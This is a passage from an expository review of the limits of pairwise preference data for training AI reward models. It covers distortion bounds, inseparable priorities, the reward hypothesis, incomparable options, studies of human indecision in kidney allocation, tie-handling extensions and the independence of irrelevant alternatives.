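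Labels on single prompts don't reveal how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical question, and model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts. B wins two of the three prompts, but if the medical improvement is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6 overall.

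Their main theorem is that no algorithm that uses only ordinal labels can pick the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. For example, suppose two models differ on just two prompts. The first gives a better answer about a drug, and the second tells a better joke. One developer runs a health service and cares more about the drug answer, while another runs a comedy site and cares more about the joke. Both developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce identical labels. An algorithm that uses only the labels must give them the same model, and one of them would have preferred the other model.

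This argument doesn't depend on noise, a shortage of data or disagreement between labellers. It would also hold if labellers compared gambles instead of single answers, as long as each gamble involved answers to only one prompt. If the second developer's rewards for the joke are 1,000 times the first developer's, the two still agree about every gamble between jokes. Only a comparison across prompts, or a common unit such as money, can distinguish them. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a common scale by applying the same logistic curve to every prompt, so a 73% win rate stands for the same gain in reward on a joke as on a dose.

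The theorem depends on which models are available. If a third model combined the better drug answer with the better joke, both developers would choose it, and ordinary labels would be enough to find it. When value is a sum over prompts, a policy that gives the best answer to every prompt is always best. Exchange rates matter because training usually can't reach that policy. The network has limited capacity, and the usual penalty keeps it close to the original model.

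### Queries as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use a comparison to elections to work out how much value the wrong choice loses, which Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't show. They assume that a language model has already learned a set of strategies for answering queries, such as replying directly or checking each step, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which query. The model can't tell some queries apart, so it has to treat them alike. Each query is like a voter who ranks the strategies by how well they would answer it, and choosing one strategy for a group of indistinguishable queries is like electing one candidate for a district.

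Their simplest case has three queries that the model can't distinguish and three strategies. The following values fit their conditions.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total but doesn't give the best answer to any query. A beats each of the others on two queries out of three, so it has the highest average win rate. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained equally on all pairs would therefore score it highest. The labels would be the same if C were worth only 0.1 on every query, in which case A would be the best choice.

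Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning is often a compromise candidate like C. Backtracking, where a model stops to check and revise its work, is unnecessary on most problems but corrects the answer on some. They showed Gemini 2.0 Pro pairs of correct answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Even when they used the shortest correct answer of each kind, Gemini chose the one without backtracking 56–78% of the time, depending on the dataset and the instructions. This evidence is only suggestive because the judge was a language model. Because both answers were always correct, the experiment also left out the problems that a model gets right only by backtracking.

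The loss can be much larger with more strategies. Suppose a model has 100 strategies and receives 1,000 queries that it can't tell apart. The queries fall into ten groups of 100, and the labels show that each group has a different favourite strategy. The trained model may choose among strategies at random, but it must use at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Suppose each query in that neglected group gets a value of 1 from its favourite and almost nothing from any other strategy, while every other query gets about 0.01 from any strategy. Always using the neglected favourite would achieve a total value of about 100 + 9 = 109. The trained model achieves at most about 10 + 9 = 19, roughly a sixth as much. The labels would be the same whichever group had the high values, so no training method can prevent this. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the best strategy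 achieves about 51 times as much value as the trained model.

Voting theorists call this ratio distortion. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any method of training on comparisons, there are some utilities for which the distortion is at least a constant multiple of √m, where m is the number of strategies. This holds even when the method can request unlimited, noiseless comparisons as it goes. The result assumes that there are far more queries than strategies, and far more queries than kinds of query the model can distinguish. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* applies the same measure to labellers who disagree with one another, but in Zhao and colleagues' result the loss occurs even with a single labeller who never makes a mistake.

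### Whether noise supplies the missing information

Real labels are noisy, so choice frequencies might supply the missing preference strengths. Earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite proves that comparisons are enough to find the best policy if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the amount of noise is known and the same on every query.

Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify this assumption in practice, and that even a Bradley–Terry model may not help. In the original formula, an option's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. Suppose the strengths are the utilities themselves rather than their exponentials. Then the better answer wins 90% of the time whether the two answers are worth 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.009 and 0.001. The win rates show the ratio between the utilities of a query's answers but not their size. In this version, the worst-case loss grows in proportion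 to m, which is faster than √m even though the method has more information. This is because the earlier bound holds even if every query's utilities add up to 1, whereas here some queries can matter far more than others.

The two versions of the model fit any set of labels equally well, but they differ on what happens when one adds a constant to all the scores for a prompt. On the usual reading, this doesn't change which policy is best. If the utilities are the strengths, a score is the logarithm of a utility, so adding 4.6 to every score for a prompt makes that prompt about 100 times as important. The labels therefore can't justify the usual reading, and a developer who relies on noise to compare prompts needs other evidence that equal win rates mean equal gains.

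These are worst-case results. Zhao and colleagues first find the strategy that a training method neglects, then choose utilities that make it valuable. We have no reason to expect real utilities to be this unfavorable. The bound also weakens as models get better at telling queries apart, and it would disappear for a model that could match every query with its own best strategy. Training on plain choices did fairly well in Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with systems that differed on three prompts. Three prompts leave much less room for error than the millions a deployed model receives, but the result suggests that typical losses are smaller than the worst-case losses in the theorems.

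In theory, a little numerical information helps a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the distortion below a constant, and the number of ratings it needs grows only as the square of the logarithm of m. Ratings take effort to give, so *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proposes asking people whether a preference is "strong" or "weak", which many datasets already record. It defines a strong preference as one where the gap in utility exceeds a threshold. The answers would show which prompts matter more only if people used the same threshold for jokes as for medical questions.

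### When the right answer depends on the other cases

So far, we have treated a policy's value as a sum over prompts. A person who finds a joke about one political party acceptable might still object to a system that jokes only about that party. Because no single joke is at fault, the person can't express this objection by comparing two jokes.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study such preferences about automated decision rules. A rule assigns a decision to every case, and a person judges whole rules by several priorities, each with its own weight. Suppose a rule will award two identical grants, and the only candidates for both are Maya and Tom. Maya has two cousins, Lena, who cares only about her family, and Omar, who puts 10% of the weight on family and 90% on an equal split. A rule's family score is the share of grants Maya gets,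 and its equality score is 1 if each candidate gets a grant and 0 otherwise.

| First grant | Second grant | Value to Lena | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Maya | 1 | 0.1 |
| Maya | Tom | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Tom | Maya | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Tom | Tom | 0 | 0 |

If we ask each cousin who should get the first grant, without saying who will get the second, Lena says Maya. Omar's answer depends on the second grant. If it goes to Tom, giving the first to Maya is better by 0.95, but if it goes to Maya, giving the first to Tom is better by 0.85. If he weighs the two possibilities equally, choosing Maya is better by 0.05 on average, so he also says Maya. The same happens with the second grant. A developer who assumes that value is a sum over grants would conclude that both cousins want Maya to get everything. That rule is worth only 0.1 to Omar, who would get 0.95 from splitting the grants.

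Omar's average lead for Maya is a tenth of Lena's, so if the two were equally noisy, he would choose Maya less often. But if he were a tenth as noisy as Lena, they would choose Maya equally often. The developer can't tell these possibilities apart without knowing how noisy each person is.

Preferences like Omar's conflict with the independence axiom that Whitfill and Slocum assume. Someone who cares only about equality finds the two split rules equally good and the two lopsided rules equally bad. If we describe a rule only by its probabilities in each case, an even mixture of the split rules is the same as an even mixture of the lopsided rules, because both toss a separate coin for each grant. By independence, a mixture of two equally good rules is as good as either one, so the coin-tossing rule would have to be as good as a split rule and also as good as a lopsided one, which is impossible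 for someone who prefers the split.

### Priorities that leave no trace and priorities that mislead

A priority is separable if the choice it favors in one case doesn't depend on what the rule does in other cases. Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly separable if how strongly it favors that choice doesn't depend on the other cases either. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model and similar models correspond exactly to people whose priorities are all perfectly separable and who can always decide. A priority is inseparable if the choice it favors can reverse depending on what the rule does in other cases, as with Omar's concern for equality.

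Some priorities are perfectly inseparable. For every question, such a priority favours one option under half of the possible rules for the other cases, and favours the other option by the same amount under the other half. If people give all these rules equal consideration, the two halves cancel, and the priority has no effect on any answer. Its weight could be anything from zero to just below one, and only the apparent level of noise in the data would change. Even a developer who knew that a person had such a priority could not learn from local comparisons how much it mattered.

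Equal treatment can be a priority of this kind. Suppose two loan applicants differ only in ethnicity, and a person wants them to receive the same decision. When the person is asked about the first applicant alone, this priority favours approval if the second is approved and refusal if the second is refused, so it favours neither overall. Egalitarianism can also be perfectly inseparable in some tasks, as can proportionality, which requires that each group receive a set share of the benefits.

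Other inseparable priorities do affect the answers, but a developer who assumes separability will misread those answers. Suppose someone wants Maya to receive 60% of the grants and Tom 40%, and judges a rule by adding up the squared differences between each share and its target. The penalty is 0.02 for a split, 0.32 if Maya gets both grants and 0.72 if Tom gets both. When asked about one grant, this person has more to gain from preventing Tom from getting both (0.70) than from preventing Maya from getting both (0.30), so they choose Maya each time. The developer again concludes that Maya should have both grants, although a split is far closer to what the person wants. With targets of 50% and 50%, the two gains would be equal, so the answers would not reveal the priority.

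If the developer knew that the person cared about proportionality, the answers in the 60–40 case would show which candidate has the higher target. But a model that scores each decision separately gives those answers the wrong meaning. Flanigan and Si add that inseparable priorities can produce answers that no separable model fits, including cycles. Some of the inconsistency in comparison data may come from this.

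These results depend on how people answer when a question leaves out the other cases. Flanigan and Si assume that people treat all possible rules for the other cases alike. If Omar expected the second grant to go to Maya, he would give the first to Tom, and his concern for equality would show up in the data. But the developer would need to know what he expected, which ordinary comparison datasets don't record.

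### Adding up value over time

Reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption about the steps of a single run when it trains a system to maximise the discounted sum of the rewards from each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which preferences fit this form. It considers preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories.

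Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms guarantee that each history has a value u. One could then define the reward for a step as how much it raises u, but that amount might depend on everything that happened before. For the reward to depend only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In the simplest case, later rewards count fully. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets a good holiday or a dull one, and one of the two must begin with an hour's delay. The axiom requires the person not to care which holiday is delayed. The chance of a delay is 50% either way, so anyone who cares must think the delay spoils one holiday more than the other.

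With discounting, putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the strength of preference between them but never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is a step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the step's reward and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. The discount may differ from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already shown that a plain sum of rewards can fail even when earlier steps never reverse later preferences, and that a multiplier like γ is then needed as well.

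Omar's preferences violate the fifth axiom if the rule awards the grants one after the other. If Maya gets the first grant, he wants Tom to get the second, and if Tom gets the first, he wants Maya to get the second. Changing the first step reverses his preference about the next. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a general result from 2021 that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward for single steps can express.

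A developer can often fix this by adding the relevant history to the description of the current situation. If the system keeps a record of who received the first grant, rewarding it for giving the second to the other candidate produces the split Omar wants. A policy that serves millions of separate users usually has no record of its other conversations, so this fix is harder to apply across prompts.

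Some goals also limit a total across many answers. For example, a developer might want the most helpful system whose average rate of harmful answers stays below some limit. Whether one more risky answer is acceptable then depends on how much of that limit the other answers have used up. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can violate both independence and continuity, so they can conflict with the basic axioms as well as with the fifth.

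Even when value does add up over time, people's choices may not reflect the sum. Developers often ask people to compare short clips of a system's behaviour. Suppose a robot heads towards its goal in one clip and away from it in the other, and earns no reward in either. A model based on summed rewards predicts an even split, but most people would surely choose the first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best possible, predicted people's choices between clips better than summed reward did. The paper therefore compares complete runs that begin and end in the same state. But a single label on a long run gives little indication of which steps made it better.

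### Asking about whole policies

The direct remedy is to ask people which of two policies they prefer. One such question would distinguish Lena from Omar, because Lena would choose a rule that gives Maya both grants and Omar would choose a rule that splits them.

Comparing whole policies takes enormous effort for real systems. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two full language models. The number of policies also grows very quickly with the number of cases. Twenty cases with two options each require only 20 single-case comparisons but allow more than a million policies.

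If value is a sum over prompts, developers can ask about two prompts at once instead of comparing whole policies. For instance, they can ask whether a person would rather have the correct dose and a flat joke or the wrong dose and a good joke. Conjoint measurement uses the same kind of trade-off, with attributes in place of prompts. A rich enough set of these questions would put all the prompts on a common scale. Inseparable priorities can require questions about more than two prompts. A question about equal treatment of two applicants needs only two cases, but a concern for proportionality may involve thousands of decisions. A person could judge a summary of those decisions, such as the share of grants that went to each group, but somebody first has to decide what to include in the summary.

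Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words. The developer would turn each description into a formula, then use comparisons to estimate the weights. Perfectly inseparable priorities would still need another kind of question, since local comparisons provide no evidence about their weights. Flanigan and Si have not yet tested the proposal on people, and they acknowledge that translating words into formulas could introduce errors. For instance, "Maya should get 60%" might mean that a rule should come as close to 60% as possible, or that any rule that misses 60% fails. With two grants, a split is best under the first reading, but all four rules tie under the second because none can give Maya exactly 60%.

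## Options a person cannot rank, and what a forced choice does to them

Omar could say who should get the first grant once he knew what would happen to the second, but some choices stay hard even when the question leaves nothing out. Suppose someone has just learned that they have an incurable illness and asks a language model what to expect. Answer A gives the survival figures plainly. Answer B is mostly comforting and offers the figures if the person wants them. A labeller who cares about both candour and kindness may think neither answer is better without thinking they are equally good. The answers are then incomparable for that labeller. The theorem about rankings assumed completeness, which rules out such pairs, and a forced choice gives the labeller no way to report them.

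### A small improvement that settles nothing

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Let A+ be answer A with one clumsy sentence repaired. The labeller prefers A+ to A but still has no preference between A+ and B, because the repair doesn't settle whether figures matter more than comfort. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B, and the labeller should prefer it. So A and B are not equally good. Savage's child, who couldn't choose between a bicycle and a pony even after a bell was added to the bicycle, may be in the same position.

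A labeller who can't choose between two answers may have a ranking but not know it yet. Such ignorance is common in labelling. For example, someone who can't choose between two doses of a drug may only need a reference book. But ignorance doesn't explain every case. In the philosopher Ruth Chang's example, you compare a cup of coffee with a cup of tea. You may be sure that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than this tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what else you could learn about your own taste that would let you rank the coffee and the original tea.

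### Parity and vagueness

Chang argued in 2002 that such options are comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor. She imagines a series of sculptors from that one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang holds that one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. If neither was more creative and they were not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them. Critics reply that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter but removing thousands does.

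John Broome argued in 1997 that most of these cases are vague. He compares answer B with a long series of versions of answer A, from terrible to superb. The terrible versions are worse than B, the superb ones are better, and in between is a zone where neither verdict is clear. If the versions in this zone were truly incomparable with B, the zone's upper edge would probably be blurred. Near that edge, it would be false that B is better, but not clearly false that the version of A is better. Broome thinks this difference is enough to make the version of A better, in which case the edge cannot be blurred. So either the zone has perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe, or it is indeterminate throughout the zone which answer is better. His critics mostly reject the step from "not clearly false" to "better".

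Choices are unlikely to settle this dispute, because Chang and Broome both expect people to have no clear preference over a range of improvements. They disagree about how to describe that range. Even if Chang is right, options on a par still meet the definition of incomparable options.

### A set of scores in place of one

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and kept the others. He proved that, under a continuity condition, there is still a utility function that gives every preferred gamble a higher average utility than the alternative. But a higher average doesn't always reflect a preference, because when a person doesn't rank two gambles, which one has the higher average may depend on the function chosen.

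Using a set of utility functions can avoid this problem. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave axioms under which a person finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in some set. If one gamble has a higher expected utility under some of the functions and a lower one under others, the person doesn't rank the pair.

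For example, give A 9 for candour and 3 for kindness, and give B the reverse. The labeller puts a weight *w* on candour and 1 − *w* on kindness, but their values leave *w* open between 0.4 and 0.6. A's lead over B is

(9w + 3(1 − w)) − (3w + 9(1 − w)) = 12w − 6

which runs from −1.2 to 1.2. The answers are incomparable because the sign depends on the weight. Suppose A+ scores 0.5 more than A on both attributes. It beats A at every weight, but its lead over B runs from −0.7 to 1.7, so the labeller still can't rank A+ and B. An improvement of 1.5 would make A better than B at every weight.

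Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, use a similar structure to argue that incomparability comes in degrees. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every preference ordering a person could fittingly have, and "almost better" if it ranks higher in nearly all of them. They think Einstein and Bach are incomparable as geniuses, but that replacing Bach with Chopin, Schumann and finally Salieri makes it steadily easier to favour Einstein. In the candour and kindness example, if we count all weights between 0.4 and 0.6 equally, A+ ranks above B at 71% of them. An improvement of 1 would raise this to 92%.

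Like the professor's choices of meeting place, "almost better" can form a cycle even though every ordering behind it is transitive. Suppose there are ten options and ten orderings. The first ordering runs from option 1 to option 10, and each later one moves the previous ordering's top option to the bottom. Each option then ranks above the next in nine of the ten orderings, and option 10 ranks above option 1 in nine of them too. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to answer an argument in population ethics. The argument starts with a population of excellent lives and repeatedly makes it much larger and the lives slightly worse, until the population is vast and its lives are barely worth living. If every step were an improvement, the last population would be better than the first. They reply that some steps lead to a population that is only almost better.

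Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 how choices can distinguish indecision from indifference. Their data include every option that a person would be willing to choose from a menu. Our labeller would choose either answer when offered A and B, only A+ when offered A+ and A, and either A+ or B when offered all three. The usual consistency axiom forbids this pattern. If a person would choose either A or B from the pair, the axiom requires that they also be willing to choose A from any larger menu that contains both and from which they would choose B. Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom to permit the pattern. They count a person as indifferent between A and B only if the person treats them alike in comparisons with every other option. The labeller prefers A+ to A but not to B, and so is undecided between A and B.

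### What the forced choice leaves behind

A comparison dataset records which answer the labeller clicked on, but not which answers they would have been willing to choose. How often each answer is chosen therefore depends on how people answer when they have no preference. Suppose A and B split evenly, and A+ beats A 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A and B have equal scores and A+ scores 1 higher than both, so A+ should also beat B 73% of the time. Several other kinds of people would produce the same even split between A and B.

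| The person | A beats B | A+ beats B |
|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent between A and B, with Bradley–Terry noise | 50% | 73% |
| Can't rank A or A+ against B, and tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Can't rank them, and uses a random weight from 0.4 to 0.6 each time | 50% | 67% |
| Ranks every pair, but finds B hard to compare with A and A+ | 50% | 52% |

With a hundred labels, an observed 52% would therefore be strong evidence against indifference with Bradley–Terry noise, because it is more than four standard errors from 73%. But it would not establish incomparability. In the moderate utility model, it could mean that A+ is better than B by as much as it is better than A, but that the distance between A+ and B is 12.5 times the distance between A+ and A. Telling 52% from the coin-tosser's 50% would take thousands of labels, and even a clear difference might mean only that the person doesn't always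 toss a coin.

The test can also miss incomparability. The person who uses a random weight chooses A+ over B 67% of the time, which is close to what indifference predicts. People who can't rank the answers also may not split evenly between them. Someone who always chooses the more candid answer when torn would pick A over B every time, which would look like the strongest possible preference.

Larger improvements to A provide some further evidence. The coin-tosser should switch to A once A is good enough to win at every weight, while someone who finds the comparison hard might change more gradually. However, the moderate utility model can also fit a sudden switch, because its distances are flexible enough. Letting people decline to choose is a more direct test.

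A reward model ranks the answers even when the labeller can't. If the fitted scores put B slightly ahead, training with a weak penalty could make a system comfort nearly every dying patient and rarely give the figures. Replacing answers one comparison at a time can also leave the developer with a worse answer than the original. A labeller who can't rank B against either A or A+ might pick B over A+, and later A over B, even though they think A is worse than A+.

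### When people may decline to choose

In a 1992 experiment, Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine a one-day sale of CD players. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99, buy a top-quality Aiwa for $169, or wait until they had learned more. In this group, 27% chose each player and 46% waited. Another group had the same options, except that an inferior Aiwa at $105 replaced the top-quality one. In that group, 73% chose the Sony, 3% chose the Aiwa and 24% waited. People put off the decision more often when each player had an advantage, as one would expect if conflict makes choosing hard. But some people may have waited because they wanted more information.

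In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. One group of 60 had to pick a patient on each of 15 questions, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin for 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

| Way of counting | Share for the patient more people picked |
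|---|---|
| Forced choices | 83% |
| Coin available, coin flips left out | 89% |
| Coin available, each flip counted as half a vote for each patient | 77% |

The forced choices differed by a statistically significant amount from the results under both ways of treating the coin flips. The tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treated all the answers as independent although each person gave 15. If the two groups were alike, people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. Many of them apparently leaned toward one patient but preferred not to act on it.

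In one case, two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they had that option. Fitting a reward model to the forced choices would yield a strong preference based on a difference that most participants thought too small to decide who gets a kidney. Choosing the coin flip doesn't necessarily mean that people can't rank the patients, since they may agree that the lighter drinker has a slightly better claim and still think a lottery is fairer.

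McElfresh and colleagues then collected 40 answers from each of 132 people who could flip a coin instead of choosing, and compared several explanations for the 106 who did so at least once. For 27% of them, the best-fitting model was one in which people flip when the patients are close in value, and for 21% it was one in which people flip when both patients have strong claims. A general-purpose neural network fit best for 28%, though it typically predicted new answers less well than the simpler models did. A model of conflict fit best for nobody, but it defined conflict narrowly, as neither patient being better on every feature by some margin. The exact shares mean little because each person's model was fit to only 20 answers, but a single explanation seems unlikely to cover everyone.

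The same issue arose with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The preferences its creators reported in 2018 included sparing the young over the old and people of higher status over people of lower status. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in 2020 that the forced format had produced this apparent preference for unequal treatment. When they added an option to treat the lives equally, people overwhelmingly wanted the car to ignore gender, age and status.

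The Moral Machine team defended the experiment in a published reply. A forced design can in principle detect indifference to a characteristic, because the choices should then split evenly. But the case of the three and four drinks shows why they may not. People who want equal treatment may still follow a slight leaning when they have to choose who dies. So the Moral Machine may correctly measure which way people lean, and Bigman and Gray may be right that most people don't want a car to act on it. People might also choose an option labelled "equally" because it sounds fair, and a developer can't use that answer to decide what the car should do when it can't save everyone.

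### Answers that change from day to day

If people can't rank two options, their forced choices between them may vary over time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to allocate kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they asked six questions twice in every session, changing the positions of the patients and features. They analysed responses from the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that favoured the patient the person chose more often.

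On average, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three questions designed to be easy, and 86–88% of the time on three hard ones. One hard question asked people to choose between two patients. The first was underweight, had an elderly dependant, had waited five years and would gain ten years of life. The second was obese, had no dependants, had waited three years and would gain 20. The answers split 53% to 47%, but the average person gave their usual answer 86% of the time, compared with about 59% for someone who tossed a coin 20 times. So most of the even split came from disagreement between people, although individuals ranged from 50% to 100% in how often they gave their usual answer on the hard questions.

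On that question, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds otherwise, so lack of attention doesn't seem to explain the changes. Their answers were also less stable when their fitted Bradley–Terry scores for the two patients were close (a correlation of 0.43 on the hard questions), partly because the repeated answers helped to determine those scores. Indifference, conflict and difficulty could all produce slow, unstable answers to close questions, so these results can't distinguish them.

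*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports on interviews in which 20 people talked through three kidney decisions, two of them taken from the study of stability. The group split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on those two. One participant chose the patient with a dependant and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Four changed their minds about which features mattered while explaining their reasons, and four wanted more information. Flanigan and Si later searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult, and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews. The researchers had picked the two shared questions because they were hard, so this isn't an estimate of how often people hesitate in general. But it shows that a recorded choice can hide doubt, a change of mind or a request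 for facts.

Language models that supply labels in place of people may hide even more indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 which patient should get a kidney, and found that the models chose to flip a coin far less often than people did. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", rarely helped. Training four open models on 3,960 human answers made them flip more often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models had to predict individual answers without knowing whose they were.

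### What forcing costs and what "cannot say" saves

Flanigan and Si's model of a person with several priorities distinguishes conflict from indifference. It adds up the weighted reasons for each option separately. The person is indifferent if the total for both options is below a threshold, and in conflict if the total is high enough but the difference between the two sides is less than a set fraction of the total. If the threshold and the fraction are both 0.25, reasons worth 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B produce conflict, because the total is 0.58 and the difference is only 0.02. Reasons worth 0.04 and 0.02 produce indifference, because the total is only 0.06. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts the same choice probability for both pairs, 55% at the noise level in their simulations.

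One study simulated people who judge candidates for a benefit on five features, using 40 random sets of weights. A learner fitted a Bradley–Terry model to their forced choices and used the fitted weights to pick the best of five candidates. When the people were undecided, they resolved the choice in one of three ways.

| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
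| Tossed a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important feature that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is measured as a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest possible gap. Forcing a choice did little harm to typical decisions. But the errors in the weights were 14–24% of the largest possible error, which matters if a developer reports the weights as a description of what people care about. For example, people who fell back on their most important feature appeared to care about it more than they did.

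In another set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights (which can be at most 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, even though the forced choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Discarding the questions people couldn't answer left an error of 0.34. A report of indecision narrows down the weights because it shows that the reasons nearly balance or hardly matter.

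These savings depend on favourable assumptions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real labellers might press "cannot say" to avoid effort. The learner also chose each question to be as informative as possible, which most labelling projects don't do. When indecision was extremely common, forced choices with ideal noise did better.

### Why a tie is not enough

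Many datasets already let people call two answers equal, and statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow this long ago. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two such extensions, one by Rao and Kupper from 1967 and one by Davidson from 1970. In Rao and Kupper's version, an answer has to overcome a margin α to win. If A leads B by *d*, the probabilities are

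P(A wins) = σ(d − α)
P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

and the rest is the probability of a tie. With α = 1, they are as follows.

| A's lead | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) points out that ignoring ties distorts the measured strength of preference. If the model above is correct, a developer who drops the ties and fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would estimate leads of 1 and 3 as 1.4 and 3.9. The larger lead would then look 2.7 times the smaller instead of three times. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer would give 0.8 and 2.6, a ratio of about 3.3.

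But both extensions make ties most likely when the scores are equal, so they treat every tie as evidence that two answers are about equally good. Suppose a labeller can't rank A and B, marks 46% of these comparisons as ties, and splits the rest evenly. The fitted scores will be equal. If A+ scores 1 higher than A, the model predicts that ties between A+ and B will fall to 38% and that A+ will win half the time. But if the labeller still can't rank A+ and B, the results will stay about the same. Adding ties to the model therefore doesn't solve the problem that the small improvement revealed.

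A developer could separate the two cases by offering "equally good" and "each is better in a way I can't weigh" as different answers. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, distinguishing conflict from indifference hardly changed how quickly the learner found the weights, but it could still change what a developer does next. If labellers think two answers are equally good, the system can give either, and fixing a clumsy sentence in one is enough reason to prefer it. If they are torn between figures and comfort, the system might do better to ask the patient which they want.

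## How the other options and the wording of the question change the choice

A third answer on the screen or a word in the instructions may sway a labeller who is choosing between an answer that gives figures and one that offers comfort, whether or not the labeller is torn. Comparison datasets rarely show this because they hold most of the context fixed. For nearly every question, labellers see two answers side by side under one set of instructions, whereas the people who later use the system usually see a single answer.

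### From pairs to larger menus

Suppose a developer has only comparisons and wants to predict which of several drafts a person would pick. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each option in a menu S a share of the choices:

P(a from S) = exp(r(a)) / Σ exp(r(b))

where the sum runs over every option b in S. This formula obeys a condition that Duncan Luce stated in 1959, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to be the same in every menu that contains both. If a person chooses A twice as often as B when nothing else is on offer, they must still do so when C is available, whatever C is.

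*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) credits the standard counterexample to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) to a 1960 paper by Debreu. Suppose a commuter can take a car, a red bus or a blue bus, and chooses each option half the time in every pair. Under IIA, each would get a third of the choices when all three are available. But perhaps the commuter wants to drive on half of all days, and on the other days wants a bus and doesn't care about its colour. The car then gets half of the choices and each bus a quarter. The pairwise choices are the same in both cases, so they can't show which three-way prediction is right.

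Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a model that allows for either. In it, the options' values vary from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution, and two options' values may rise and fall together. The table assumes that the three options' values have the same average and variance, and that the car's value is independent of the buses' values.

| Correlation between the buses' values | Share for the car against one bus | Share for the car against both |
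|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

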